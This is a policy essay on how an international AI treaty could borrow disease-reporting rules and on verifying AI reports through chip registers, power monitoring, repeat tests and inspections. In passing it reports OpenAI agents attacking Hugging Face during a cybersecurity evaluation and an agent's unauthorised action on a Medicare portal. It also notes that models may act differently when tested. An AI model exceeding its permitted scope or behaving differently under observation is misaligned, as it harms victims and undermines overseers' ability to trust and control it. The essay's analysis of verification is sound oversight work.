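Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a health event against four questions: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours, so it could take up to 72 hours in all and still comply. A similar test might work for AI because officials can answer the questions before they know the cause. But because the fourth question is about restrictions, an official who fears that a report will bring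 them has to count that fear as a reason to report.

WHO can consider reports from doctors, the press and other sources without waiting for a government to come forward. It can then ask the government to verify them and expect a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's regional office for the Americas reports monthly averages of about 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events (PAHO, 2023). If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may still share the information with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it.

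This power came out of the SARS epidemic. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) recounts how, on 27 November 2002, WHO received an early alert about an outbreak in southern China. China dismissed WHO's first request for information. After a second request on 10 February 2003, it confirmed the outbreak but claimed to have it under control. WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March, 105 days after the first signal. Under the rules of the time, it could not warn its members about an outbreak without the affected country's consent. China had no duty to report SARS, because the old regulations covered only a few named diseases.

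### How well governments have kept the disease rules

Under the previous International Health Regulations, from 1969, governments often failed to report even the diseases the regulations named, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Governments also routinely imposed excessive restrictions on countries that did report.

The record since 2007 is better in some respects. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) covers 347 outbreaks that WHO had announced. The table shows how long the typical outbreak took to reach each stage.

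| Stage | Median days after the outbreak began |
|---|---|
| Somebody discovers the outbreak | 20 |
| The public hears about it | 32 |
| A laboratory confirms the disease | 36 |
| WHO publishes its own report | 49 |

After the new rules took effect, discovery became considerably faster, but the delay before public communication did not change significantly. The rules may have contributed little to the faster discovery, since the improvement peaked in 2005, two years before they applied. The study measures public announcements, not confidential notices to WHO, so it doesn't directly test the 24-hour deadline. It also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid completely.

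More recent evidence is also discouraging. In 2020, WHO's director-general reported that many countries had not done enough to inform the organization about outbreaks, according to Down To Earth's *Countries don’t report disease outbreaks soon enough*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, on 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received information on 3 January, about a day late. The World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* adds that the first reports from several countries were incomplete.

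Nobody outside WHO can easily tell how often such delays happen. At WHO's annual assembly in 2026, the health network Medicus Mundi International asked for more information about requests that governments had failed to answer within 24 hours, including the reasons. An AI treaty could avoid this lack of information by having its secretariat publish response times each year, without revealing the messages' contents.

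### Yearly declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. To make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work.

Members agreed on the declarations at a later review conference, not in the treaty itself, and regard them as a political commitment. The treaty's binding obligations include consulting other members about problems, according to a background paper from the United Nations (2025).

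In most years before 2020, fewer than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) submitted a declaration, although participation has risen since. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list low participation among the problems that have limited the system, along with doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate. Many declarations are also closed to the public. A speaker at a United Nations meeting in August 2025 said that members had last revised the forms in 2011, and only slightly.

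A missing declaration is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many small countries have no relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in the form. States can also submit false declarations. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Yearly declarations of chips or training runs would probably have the same weaknesses, though they would give inspectors a statement to check.

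### Inability and unwillingness

Some governments report late because they don't know what is happening. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff, money and laboratory equipment, as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles. Investing in surveillance helps with the shortages, but it doesn't stop a government from hiding an outbreak it knows about.

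Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* tried to separate states' inability to report outbreaks from their unwillingness, using data on how quickly they reported between 1996 and 2014. It found that both contributed to delays. Governments had good reasons to be unwilling. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) explains that other states cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once an outbreak becomes public.

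When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food products. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in healthcare and lost work.

The 2005 regulations are meant to limit such reactions. A government that significantly interferes with international traffic must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026). It must also avoid measures more restrictive than reasonable alternatives that offer the same protection.

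Many governments have ignored these limits. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions, but 47 states imposed them. Worsnop (2016) argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* that leaders used the barriers as political cover, to show voters they were doing something. In November 2021, South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its ability to detect new variants quickly.

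Reporting would still do some economic harm even if other governments showed all the restraint they had promised. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS. Many of those travellers may have stayed away simply out of fear. Customers and investors might likewise abandon an AI company after a report.

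### A simple incentive condition

The following condition is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real country. Suppose a government has discovered a danger and has to decide whether to report it. Let:

- *C* be the cost of reporting, such as lost trade
- *B* be the value of the help it receives in return
- *p* be the chance that others discover the danger if it stays silent
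- *L* be the added penalty for having concealed it

A government that reports loses *C* and gains *B*, so its net loss is *C* − *B*. A government that stays silent loses nothing if nobody finds out. If others do find out, it suffers the same cost *C*, plus the penalty *L*, and receives no help. Its expected loss from silence is therefore *p*(*C* + *L*), and it reports if:

*C* − *B* < *p*(*C* + *L*)

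Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of discovery that makes reporting worthwhile: *p* must exceed (*C* − *B*) / (*C* + *L*).

| Situation | *C* | *B* | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty, little help | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Large penalty, little help | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Small penalty, generous help | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Lower cost of disclosure | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.36 |

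In this example, raising the penalty by 25 has the same effect as raising the help by 5, because a government that reports is certain to receive the help but faces the penalty only if it stays silent and others find out. Lowering *C* for all governments is less effective than lowering it only for those that report, because it also makes discovery less harmful to a government that conceals. If other countries reduced *C* from 10 to 6 only for governments that report, the required chance of discovery would fall to 0.27 instead of 0.36.

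The condition assumes that an undiscovered danger does no damage, which is wrong for an epidemic. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker that weighs its options carefully, when in practice a local official may hide the problem from the capital.

### What economists have found about outbreak reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan's model is similar, with one country, its trading partners and WHO. In its basic version, nobody discovers an outbreak that the country doesn't report, so *p* is zero. The country reports only if sanctions cost it no more than WHO's help saves it.

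Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $1 billion at home, and medical help would cut the chance of one from 40% to 10%. The help is then worth $300 million, and the country reports only if it expects sanctions to cost no more than that. Sanctions on the scale of Peru's losses would keep it silent. The country also ignores deaths abroad in this calculation, so it reports less often than would be best for the world.

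Malani and Laxminarayan's model has two less obvious results. Preemptive sanctions, which trading partners sometimes impose when they suspect a hidden outbreak, encourage reporting because a country already under sanctions loses less by reporting. Better diagnostic tests can discourage reporting. Trading partners react more strongly to a more reliable positive result, so a government may prefer not to look for an outbreak or not to report one. Malani and Laxminarayan reach similar conclusions in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), using a revised model in which the country's own evidence is imperfect.

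These are theoretical results, but Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested the basic idea on meningitis in 54 African countries. They used two changes in what a country could expect after reporting:

- From 1988, after an outbreak at the Hajj pilgrimage, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccination that many could not afford. Countries had reason to fear that reporting meningitis would draw attention to their pilgrims.
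- From 1996, an international programme supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

The share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year during the first period, relative to the earlier trend. In the second, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar pattern. The fall was steepest in countries with few past cases, which could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

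Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. The evidence for the fall weakens when they use measles as a comparison, but the evidence for the rise remains strong. WHO also introduced standard meningitis reporting around 1996, which may explain part of the rise. Their study is still the most direct evidence that governments report more when they get something useful in return.

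### What changes with AI

A report about AI can hurt the state that makes it in several ways. If China told Washington that one of its models could hack into water plants, it would be admitting to a strong offensive capability, and American officials could conclude that their controls on chip exports were too loose. If the United States reported the same about one of its own models, Chinese officials could use the report to argue for more spending on a rival model. A report of stolen weights reveals poor security and may attract other thieves.

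An outbreak is bad for the country where it starts, but a dangerous AI capability may be an asset. A government that stays silent about the water-plant model avoids embarrassment and also keeps a weapon that others don't know about. Hiding an outbreak brings no equivalent benefit, so disease-reporting systems probably make AI reporting look easier than it is.

The incentive also varies with the subject of the report. The entries in this table are judgements, because no state has yet been required to send such reports.

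| Subject of the report | Main cost to the sender | Help that others could give | Chance of discovery if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Reveals weak security | Large, as foreign cloud companies could search for copies | Moderate, and higher once the thief uses the model |
| An AI agent in a foreign network | Claims for damages, suspicion of spying | Moderate, as the victim has useful logs | Moderate, as victims often fail to notice |
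| A dangerous test result | Reveals a lead, invites countermeasures | Little | Low |
| The state's own breach of the treaty | Sanctions and loss of trust | Almost none | Depends on inspections |

States would have the strongest reason to report a theft, because they would need foreign help to recover from it. They would have little reason to report a dangerous test result, even though it could give others the earliest warning. A treaty that relied on self-interest would therefore collect many reports of accidents and thefts but few of dangerous capabilities.

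However, disclosure doesn't always harm whoever makes it. OpenAI chose to publish its concern about GPT-6 Astra and still released the model to customers. A government might also want rivals to know about its lead, to deter them or to strengthen its position in negotiations. Those receiving a warning would have to consider whether it was partly a boast.

The finding about preemptive sanctions may also apply here, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, regardless of what China reports. China therefore has less to lose by reporting than it would if it could buy chips freely. But it still has something to lose, because the United States can tighten the restrictions, as it did in November 2026.

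### Accusations

A state can gain by accusing a rival of breaking the treaty, since the accusation damages the rival's reputation and may lead to sanctions. It loses by accusing itself, and usually by accusing an ally it depends on for trade or defence. A duty to report suspected noncompliance would therefore produce too many accusations against rivals and too few against allies.

Alliances are a serious obstacle to reporting dangerous AI development because most frontier developers are in two countries. British officials testing an American model, for example, might discover that its developer had broken the rules. They would have to weigh reporting the violation against the risk of damaging the alliance and losing future access to American models.

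In October 2022, Russia complained to the UN Security Council that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing banned weapons research. On 2 November, the Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it. The other ten members abstained. The permanent members split along familiar political lines, and the vote did little to show outsiders whether the charge was true.

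Even a well-founded accusation against a rival harms the accuser if it reveals how they got the information. A government that had an agent inside a foreign laboratory might stay silent to protect that person. So the absence of accusations is not good evidence that everyone is complying.

The health regulations offer a partial solution. They require a state to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if it finds evidence of a health risk abroad that could spread internationally, such as an infected traveller arriving from another country. The state reports what it has observed without having to blame anyone. With AI, a victim's government could similarly send the logs of an intrusion and let a technical body decide who was responsible. That body could ask the suspected state for an explanation in private before telling other members. It could also record which accusations proved false,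 so that a government that made them carelessly would lose credibility.

### Making it worthwhile to report

The condition above suggests four ways to make reporting more attractive: more help, less retaliation, heavier penalties, and some advantage that only reporting states receive.

Help is the incentive with the best evidence, which comes from the meningitis vaccine programme. For AI, help could include engineers to contain an incident, early access to software fixes, and searches for stolen weights by cloud companies abroad. States should promise this help in advance. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, WHO cannot use medical help as an incentive during an outbreak, because it will want to contain the disease whatever the country did earlier. The help should also depend on evidence, as the vaccine programme did with its threshold, so that states don't invent incidents to obtain it.

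Agreeing on what states get in return for reporting takes time. Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu because it wanted access to the resulting vaccines. Years later, WHO's members are still negotiating rules for sharing samples and their benefits. In May 2026, they postponed the decision to a special session later that year or to the 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026). States could start an AI reporting system by offering practical help and leave larger benefits, such as access to advanced models, for later.

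A limit on retaliation is harder to enforce. For example, members could agree that for 90 days they won't use a report as grounds for new export controls, and that they will explain any exception within 48 hours. They would still need the right to protect themselves by blocking a dangerous agent or disconnecting a network. In 2009, 47 states disregarded WHO's advice, which suggests that many governments would break such a promise under domestic pressure. A government could also impose the controls and cite another reason. The promise might restrain mild reactions, but a state with a serious secret shouldn't rely on it.

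Penalties for concealment need to be smaller for a government that reports late than for one that stays silent. If the full penalty applied as soon as a government missed a 24-hour deadline, the government would gain nothing by reporting on the second day and might as well keep hoping that nobody finds out. Safe harbours for developers follow the same logic within a country.

Reciprocity would require the fewest new institutions and procedures. States that reported would receive other members' routine information, such as test methods and findings about capabilities, and states that didn't would lose access. This would matter most to countries without frontier developers, which depend on others for such findings. But a state that reports nothing may have nothing to report, so members would have to exclude states only for proven concealment, not for filing few reports. Members should never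 withhold an urgent warning, even from an excluded state, because the people at risk would usually have had no part in the decision to conceal.

### Who could punish a state that stays silent

A penalty deters concealment only if someone can impose it. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States or China could veto any against itself or a close ally. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule doesn't cover sanctions. The Council might act against a small state that hid a dangerous AI project, if no permanent member was protecting that state.

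States cannot rely on courts to enforce reporting. The nuclear Convention lets a state take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if it is still unresolved after a year, but members can opt out of both, as the United States and China did. The health regulations have no penalty for failing to report.

WHO can tell its members about a hidden outbreak without a vote in the Council. Members can then impose their own restrictions, so a government gains less from hiding an outbreak. Ge found that reports of outbreaks in countries politically distant from the United States and its allies rose after WHO gained this power, with no similar rise for countries distant from China or Russia. The paper is a draft, and it counts the notices that WHO published, which is an imperfect measure of governments' willingness to report.

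If Ge is right, an international AI agency with the same power would put the most pressure on states that already have poor relations with the West. It would put less pressure on the United States, because punishing the country would be expensive for its trading partners. States may find it hard to agree on giving an agency this power, because Beijing could see it as working mainly against China and its friends.

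Washington and Beijing could still penalise each other directly. Either could suspend the exchange of test methods if it caught the other hiding an incident. States could also refuse market access, without an international vote, to a company whose government had concealed its incident. These penalties are modest, so they would deter concealment only if discovery were fairly likely. With the costs in the first row of the incentive table and a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 150, or 15 times the cost of reporting.

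## How a report can be checked

To make discovery more likely, other governments need ways to check whether a report is true, whether silence means nothing happened, and whether an accusation is sound. A different party holds the evidence in each case.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a report of a training run true? | Training code, saved copies of the model, chip records | The developer and the data centre |
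| Is a report of a dangerous capability true? | A repeat of the test on the same model | The developer |
| Is a report of an AI agent's intrusion true? | The agent's transcripts, matched with the victim's logs | The developer and the victim |
| Does silence mean that nothing happened? | A full account of large groups of chips, agents' logs, staff testimony | Mostly the silent state and its companies |
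| Is an accusation sound? | The accuser's intelligence, and access to the suspected site | The accuser and the accused |

A true report is usually the easiest to confirm, because the sender wants to be believed and can hand over evidence. Services Australia confirmed OpenAI's claim about the Medicare portal a day after it began checking.

When a country reports nothing, its silence is much harder to check, because nobody can prove that nothing happened anywhere in the country. Inspectors can only look where a breach would probably have left traces, and grow more confident that there was no breach if they find none. An accusation at least gives them a place to look, but the accuser may refuse to explain how it knows, and the accused controls the site.

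*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides the problem for large-scale computing into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers used their declared chips as they claim, that those uses follow the rules, that declared data centres have no hidden uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of breach that is hardest to catch. If three of the checks would each catch 95% of breaches and the fourth only 30%, the system would catch about 30% of a careful cheat's breaches.

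### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest worked scheme is the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, like Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, but it also spells out how to check them. A Coalition Technical Body would do much of the work, under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The scheme would work like this:

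1. Within 120 days, each state registers every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and houses them at declared sites. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.
2. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the state reports the planned amount of computing and gives the technical body supervised access to the code and data.
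3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve the run in writing. They may not take storage devices away with them.
4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.
5. Afterwards, it can test the finished model.
6. A state that suspects another can ask for an explanation. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the first state can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.

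Requiring approval in advance makes a missing report easier to interpret. If inspectors find a large training run that nobody reported, the state has broken the agreement, whatever the model can do.

Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. But governments could adopt parts of the scheme, such as the register or the deadlines for answering questions, without accepting the ban.

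### Finding the chips

A state's register lists only what it admits to owning. Other governments can compare the list with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and data on electricity use. Their chance of finding a hidden site depends mostly on its size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly hidden chips could reach the banned level with their ratings of some of the methods foreign governments could use.

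| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Very useful methods | Partly useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections | Interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | The same | Interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections | Satellites, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections | Interviews |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records | Inspections, interviews |

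Sites with around 1,000 chips are the most worrying. Such a site might not stand out in satellite images, yet it could finish a banned training run in 12 days, well before the next update of the register.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce. 1,000 hidden chips would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a state that wanted to finish sooner would have to build a facility large enough to show up in satellite images. The low thresholds in both drafts cover more models but make hidden training much harder to detect.

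Satellites can detect substations, transmission lines and waste heat. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use a lot of power, and an image of a building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out.

Official sales records would show smuggled chips in the wrong place. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 is enough for a large secret project. New chips are easier to follow, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could track each chip from the factory.

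Akash Wasil, who co-wrote the draft treaty, and other colleagues surveyed ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They group them by what they require: little or no access to the suspected country, that country's permission, or special rules about hardware. Methods that need no permission matter most when a state is silent, because they can give other governments a reason to ask for access.

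### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One approach is to compare the total amount of computing with the declared work. Sensors record how much power the chips draw, and inspectors use that to estimate how much computing the chips did. If the declared jobs explain only part of it, the chips were also running something undeclared.

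Sensors may not be precise enough to detect a small undeclared training run at a large site. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares a month of ordinary work, or 300,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. That is just under 4% of the site's month, so sensors with a 5% margin of error could miss it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use 0.4% of the month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 39% of the larger site's month, which even crude sensors should detect.

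Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared training run:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data and code it used between them.
2. Inspectors pick some intervals at random.
3. On computers they trust, they start from one saved copy, repeat the training and compare the result with the next copy.

If 5% of the intervals are false and a repeat always exposes a false one, checking 20 intervals gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 95%. In practice, a developer may be able to forge records that pass, so Baker and colleagues say that inspectors need further tests. A successful repeat shows that the declared run took place but doesn't rule out another run on the same chips, so inspectors would also need power measurements.

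A simpler idea, which Scher and colleagues suggest as one option, is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but would struggle to train anything large. However, Baker and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on text that other models generate. Producing that text looks like ordinary use, so the distinction between using and training a model is becoming less helpful.

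More precise methods are not ready. Devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips, but the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment. Chips could also keep signed records of their own work, but the owner might tamper with them, and the inspecting state might not trust the chip's maker. Scher and colleagues expect ideal tamper-resistant chip features to take another two to five years to develop. Until more precise methods are available, they would rely on inspectors with continuous access and require chips to be off wherever inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

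Direct access to a developer's records already works on a small scale. The outside researchers who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. They would probably also have needed staff messages and alarm records to establish when the company learned of the unauthorised behaviour.

### What computing records leave out

Tracking chips works for large training runs because these runs need thousands of chips for weeks or months. The other subjects of a report may leave no unusual trace in computing records.

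A dangerous capability doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to check a model's safety directly. The stand-in also gets worse with time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, if a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, an equally capable model would take about 10^24 a little over four years later. A new way of prompting can also bring out an ability in an old model without any further training.

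A thief needs almost no computing to copy a model's weights and not much to run the model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 500 billion weights at one byte each. MIRI's register begins at 16 of these chips, so a thief could run a large stolen model on equipment that nobody has to declare.

A misbehaving agent is harder still to find this way, because it may run on declared chips during an approved test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A power meter would have shown only that the data centre was busy. Somebody had to review what the agents wrote and did, or hear from the victim, to notice the attack.

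Baker and colleagues limit their survey to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and concede that small deployments of a frontier model might also be dangerous. So even a perfect chip register would leave most of the subjects in Article VIII unchecked. To check those, governments would need model tests, agents' logs and people willing to talk.

### Testing a model again

If a developer reports that its model can attack water plants, an independent body could repeat the test. The developer should record a digital fingerprint of the weights when it makes the report, so that the body can confirm it received the same model. The body also needs the same software tools and similar computing time, because an agent that fails in one hour might succeed in ten.

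Reproducing a reported capability is strong evidence that it exists, but failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used poor prompts or too little time. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

MIRI's draft would let the technical body run such tests at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. States could see a summary of the results, but would get access to another state's model only with the owner's permission. The tests would cover only declared models, so a state could hide a capability by not declaring the model that has it. Repeat testing is therefore more useful for checking reports than for finding unreported models.

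To check a report of an intrusion, investigators can compare the developer's transcripts with the victim's logs. The transcripts show what the developer's agent tried to do, and the logs show which computers connected and what they read. If the times and network addresses match, the report is probably true. The victim's logs are especially useful because the developer can't edit them.

### Interviewing staff

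People can reveal what no sensor would pick up, such as a test result that managers decided not to report. Interviews also need no new technology. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, and would place auditors in some high-risk organisations.

Large projects are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it is then 94% if 287 people know and 18% if 20 do.

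Real employees don't decide independently, because they share the same employer, loyalties and fears. A government could also choose a small team for its discretion and keep it under surveillance. As AI systems do more of the engineering, a secret project may need fewer people. Interviews are therefore a better check on a big company than on a small military laboratory.

MIRI's draft also lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. But researchers are unlikely to accuse their own government while one of its officials is in the room. Private interviews would produce better evidence, and legal protection for whistleblowers is also important.

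### How much a warning proves

Suppose inspectors have a list of 10,000 suspected sites, and 1% of them are in breach. A check, such as a search for unusual power use, catches 90% of the breaches but flags 5% of the compliant sites.

| | Sites in breach | Innocent sites | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected sites | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by one check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |

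Although the check is fairly accurate, a flagged site has only a 15% chance of being in breach, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. A government that accused every flagged site would therefore usually be wrong. If a second check with the same accuracy also flags the site, the chance of a breach rises to about 77%.

Combining checks works only if they fail for different reasons. An aluminium smelter uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it could look suspicious both on a power meter and in a thermal image, and the second flag would add very little. A sales record or an interview would be a better second check.

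Requiring both checks to flag a site also means missing 19 of the 100 sites in breach, instead of the 10 that one check misses. A site that passes one check could still be in breach, but the chance falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

The likelihood that a site is in breach before it is checked matters as much as the quality of the check. If intelligence narrows the list of sites to a group in which 20% are in breach, a site flagged once has an 82% chance of being in breach. Governments should therefore use cheap checks widely and save intrusive ones for sites that already look suspicious.

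The response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. Baker and colleagues list options for ambiguous cases, from requesting clarification or running a focused investigation to temporarily pausing use of the chips or imposing partial penalties. A 15% chance of a breach justifies a question but not a public accusation. At 77%, an inspection seems reasonable, but sanctions would punish an innocent party almost a quarter of the time.

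Baker and colleagues also suggest using a failure to report as evidence. A cloud company or host government should normally notice a breach before foreigners do, so its silence may mean it is involved. The Medicare case is a reason for caution, because OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agent had done and the US government may have known nothing about it. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of concealment if it continues after someone has raised the alarm.

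### Checking without exposing secrets

Better checks tend to reveal more of a developer's secrets. An inspector who reads a developer's training code can confirm what the company is building but may also learn how to build it. Under MIRI's draft, Chinese inspectors would approve American training runs and American inspectors would approve Chinese ones. The rule against removing storage devices protects the weights, which are far too large to memorise, but not a training method that an engineer could describe in a sentence.

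To protect government secrets, MIRI's draft would allow lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies' data centres. States would probably insist on this, but a sensitive site is also the obvious place for a secret project.

One solution is a check that gives only a yes or no. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it. A test could work as follows:

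1. The developer and the inspectors agree on a program and examine its code.
2. The developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply encrypted test questions. Only the agreed program, running on particular chips, can unlock them.
3. The program runs the test, gives a result of "pass" or "fail", and signs it so that both sides know where it came from.

The inspectors test the model without seeing its weights. The developer never sees their questions, so it can't prepare the model for them. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy tools, but they expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A pilot between partners who trust each other is also a much easier case than a test between rival governments.

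Another option is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state makes sure almost nothing but the result leaves the building. This avoids relying on the security of a single chip, but both governments would have to build and staff the centre before they needed it.

A more elegant cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data, but it is still far too slow for large models. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. At that rate, one second of ordinary work would take nearly six days. The versions they reviewed also failed to hide the model's design.

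A yes-or-no answer reveals very little about the weights, since it is a single bit and a large model's weights contain trillions. But that bit can still be a valuable secret, such as whether the model can break into water plants. The two sides would have to agree on the permitted questions in advance and limit how many times anyone may ask them.

The same approach could keep the details of security flaws secret. To confirm that a model can attack a particular control system, testers could run it against a sealed copy of that system and release only whether the attack succeeded. Other governments would get a reliable warning without getting the attack code.

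### Protecting the source of an accusation

An accuser also has sources to protect. But if Washington accused Beijing of hiding a data centre and kept the evidence secret, other governments would have to take Washington's word for it.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that an international body can help with this problem by keeping information secret, although people usually expect such bodies to increase transparency. A state gives its intelligence to the body in confidence. The body's experts compare it with what they already know, investigate, and publish a conclusion without exposing the source.

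Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Using data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and on cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that states shared more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency made important changes in the early 1990s, as the Cold War was ending, so better protection may not fully explain these results. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment.

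They also point out that states with good intelligence services gain influence because they can choose which suspicions to pass on, and that the public and smaller members have to trust conclusions they can't fully check. For AI, most of that influence would probably belong to the United States and China, which would also be the main suspects.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body is supposed to protect confidential information, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives that is relevant to compliance, unfiltered. If Britain sent in a tip about a secret Chinese project, the body would apparently have to pass it to Beijing. The same would apply to evidence from a Chinese employee. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the details of a report can easily reveal who wrote it.

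A better rule would let the sender decide who may see the intelligence it shares, and never require the body to show it to the accused. Intelligence services already use a similar rule when they share information with each other. The accused still needs a fair chance to respond, so the body should use this intelligence only to decide where to look, and base any finding on evidence it can show to both sides.

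Even good intelligence can't force a government to let inspectors in. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied partly on American satellite images when it asked for a special inspection in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries learned something from the refusal, but they could not learn from it what was inside the buildings.

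### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet Baker and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by the Arms Control Association, report that nobody has ever conducted a challenge inspection.

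Governments have had suspicions in that time, so a lack of suspicion is unlikely to be the whole reason. A state that demands an inspection may have to reveal some of what it knows, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The greatest risk is probably that the inspectors find nothing. Suppose the evidence points to a 77% chance of a breach, and an inspection would find 90% of breaches and never wrongly find one. A clean result would still leave about a 25% chance that the state is guilty, but the state would claim it had proved its innocence.

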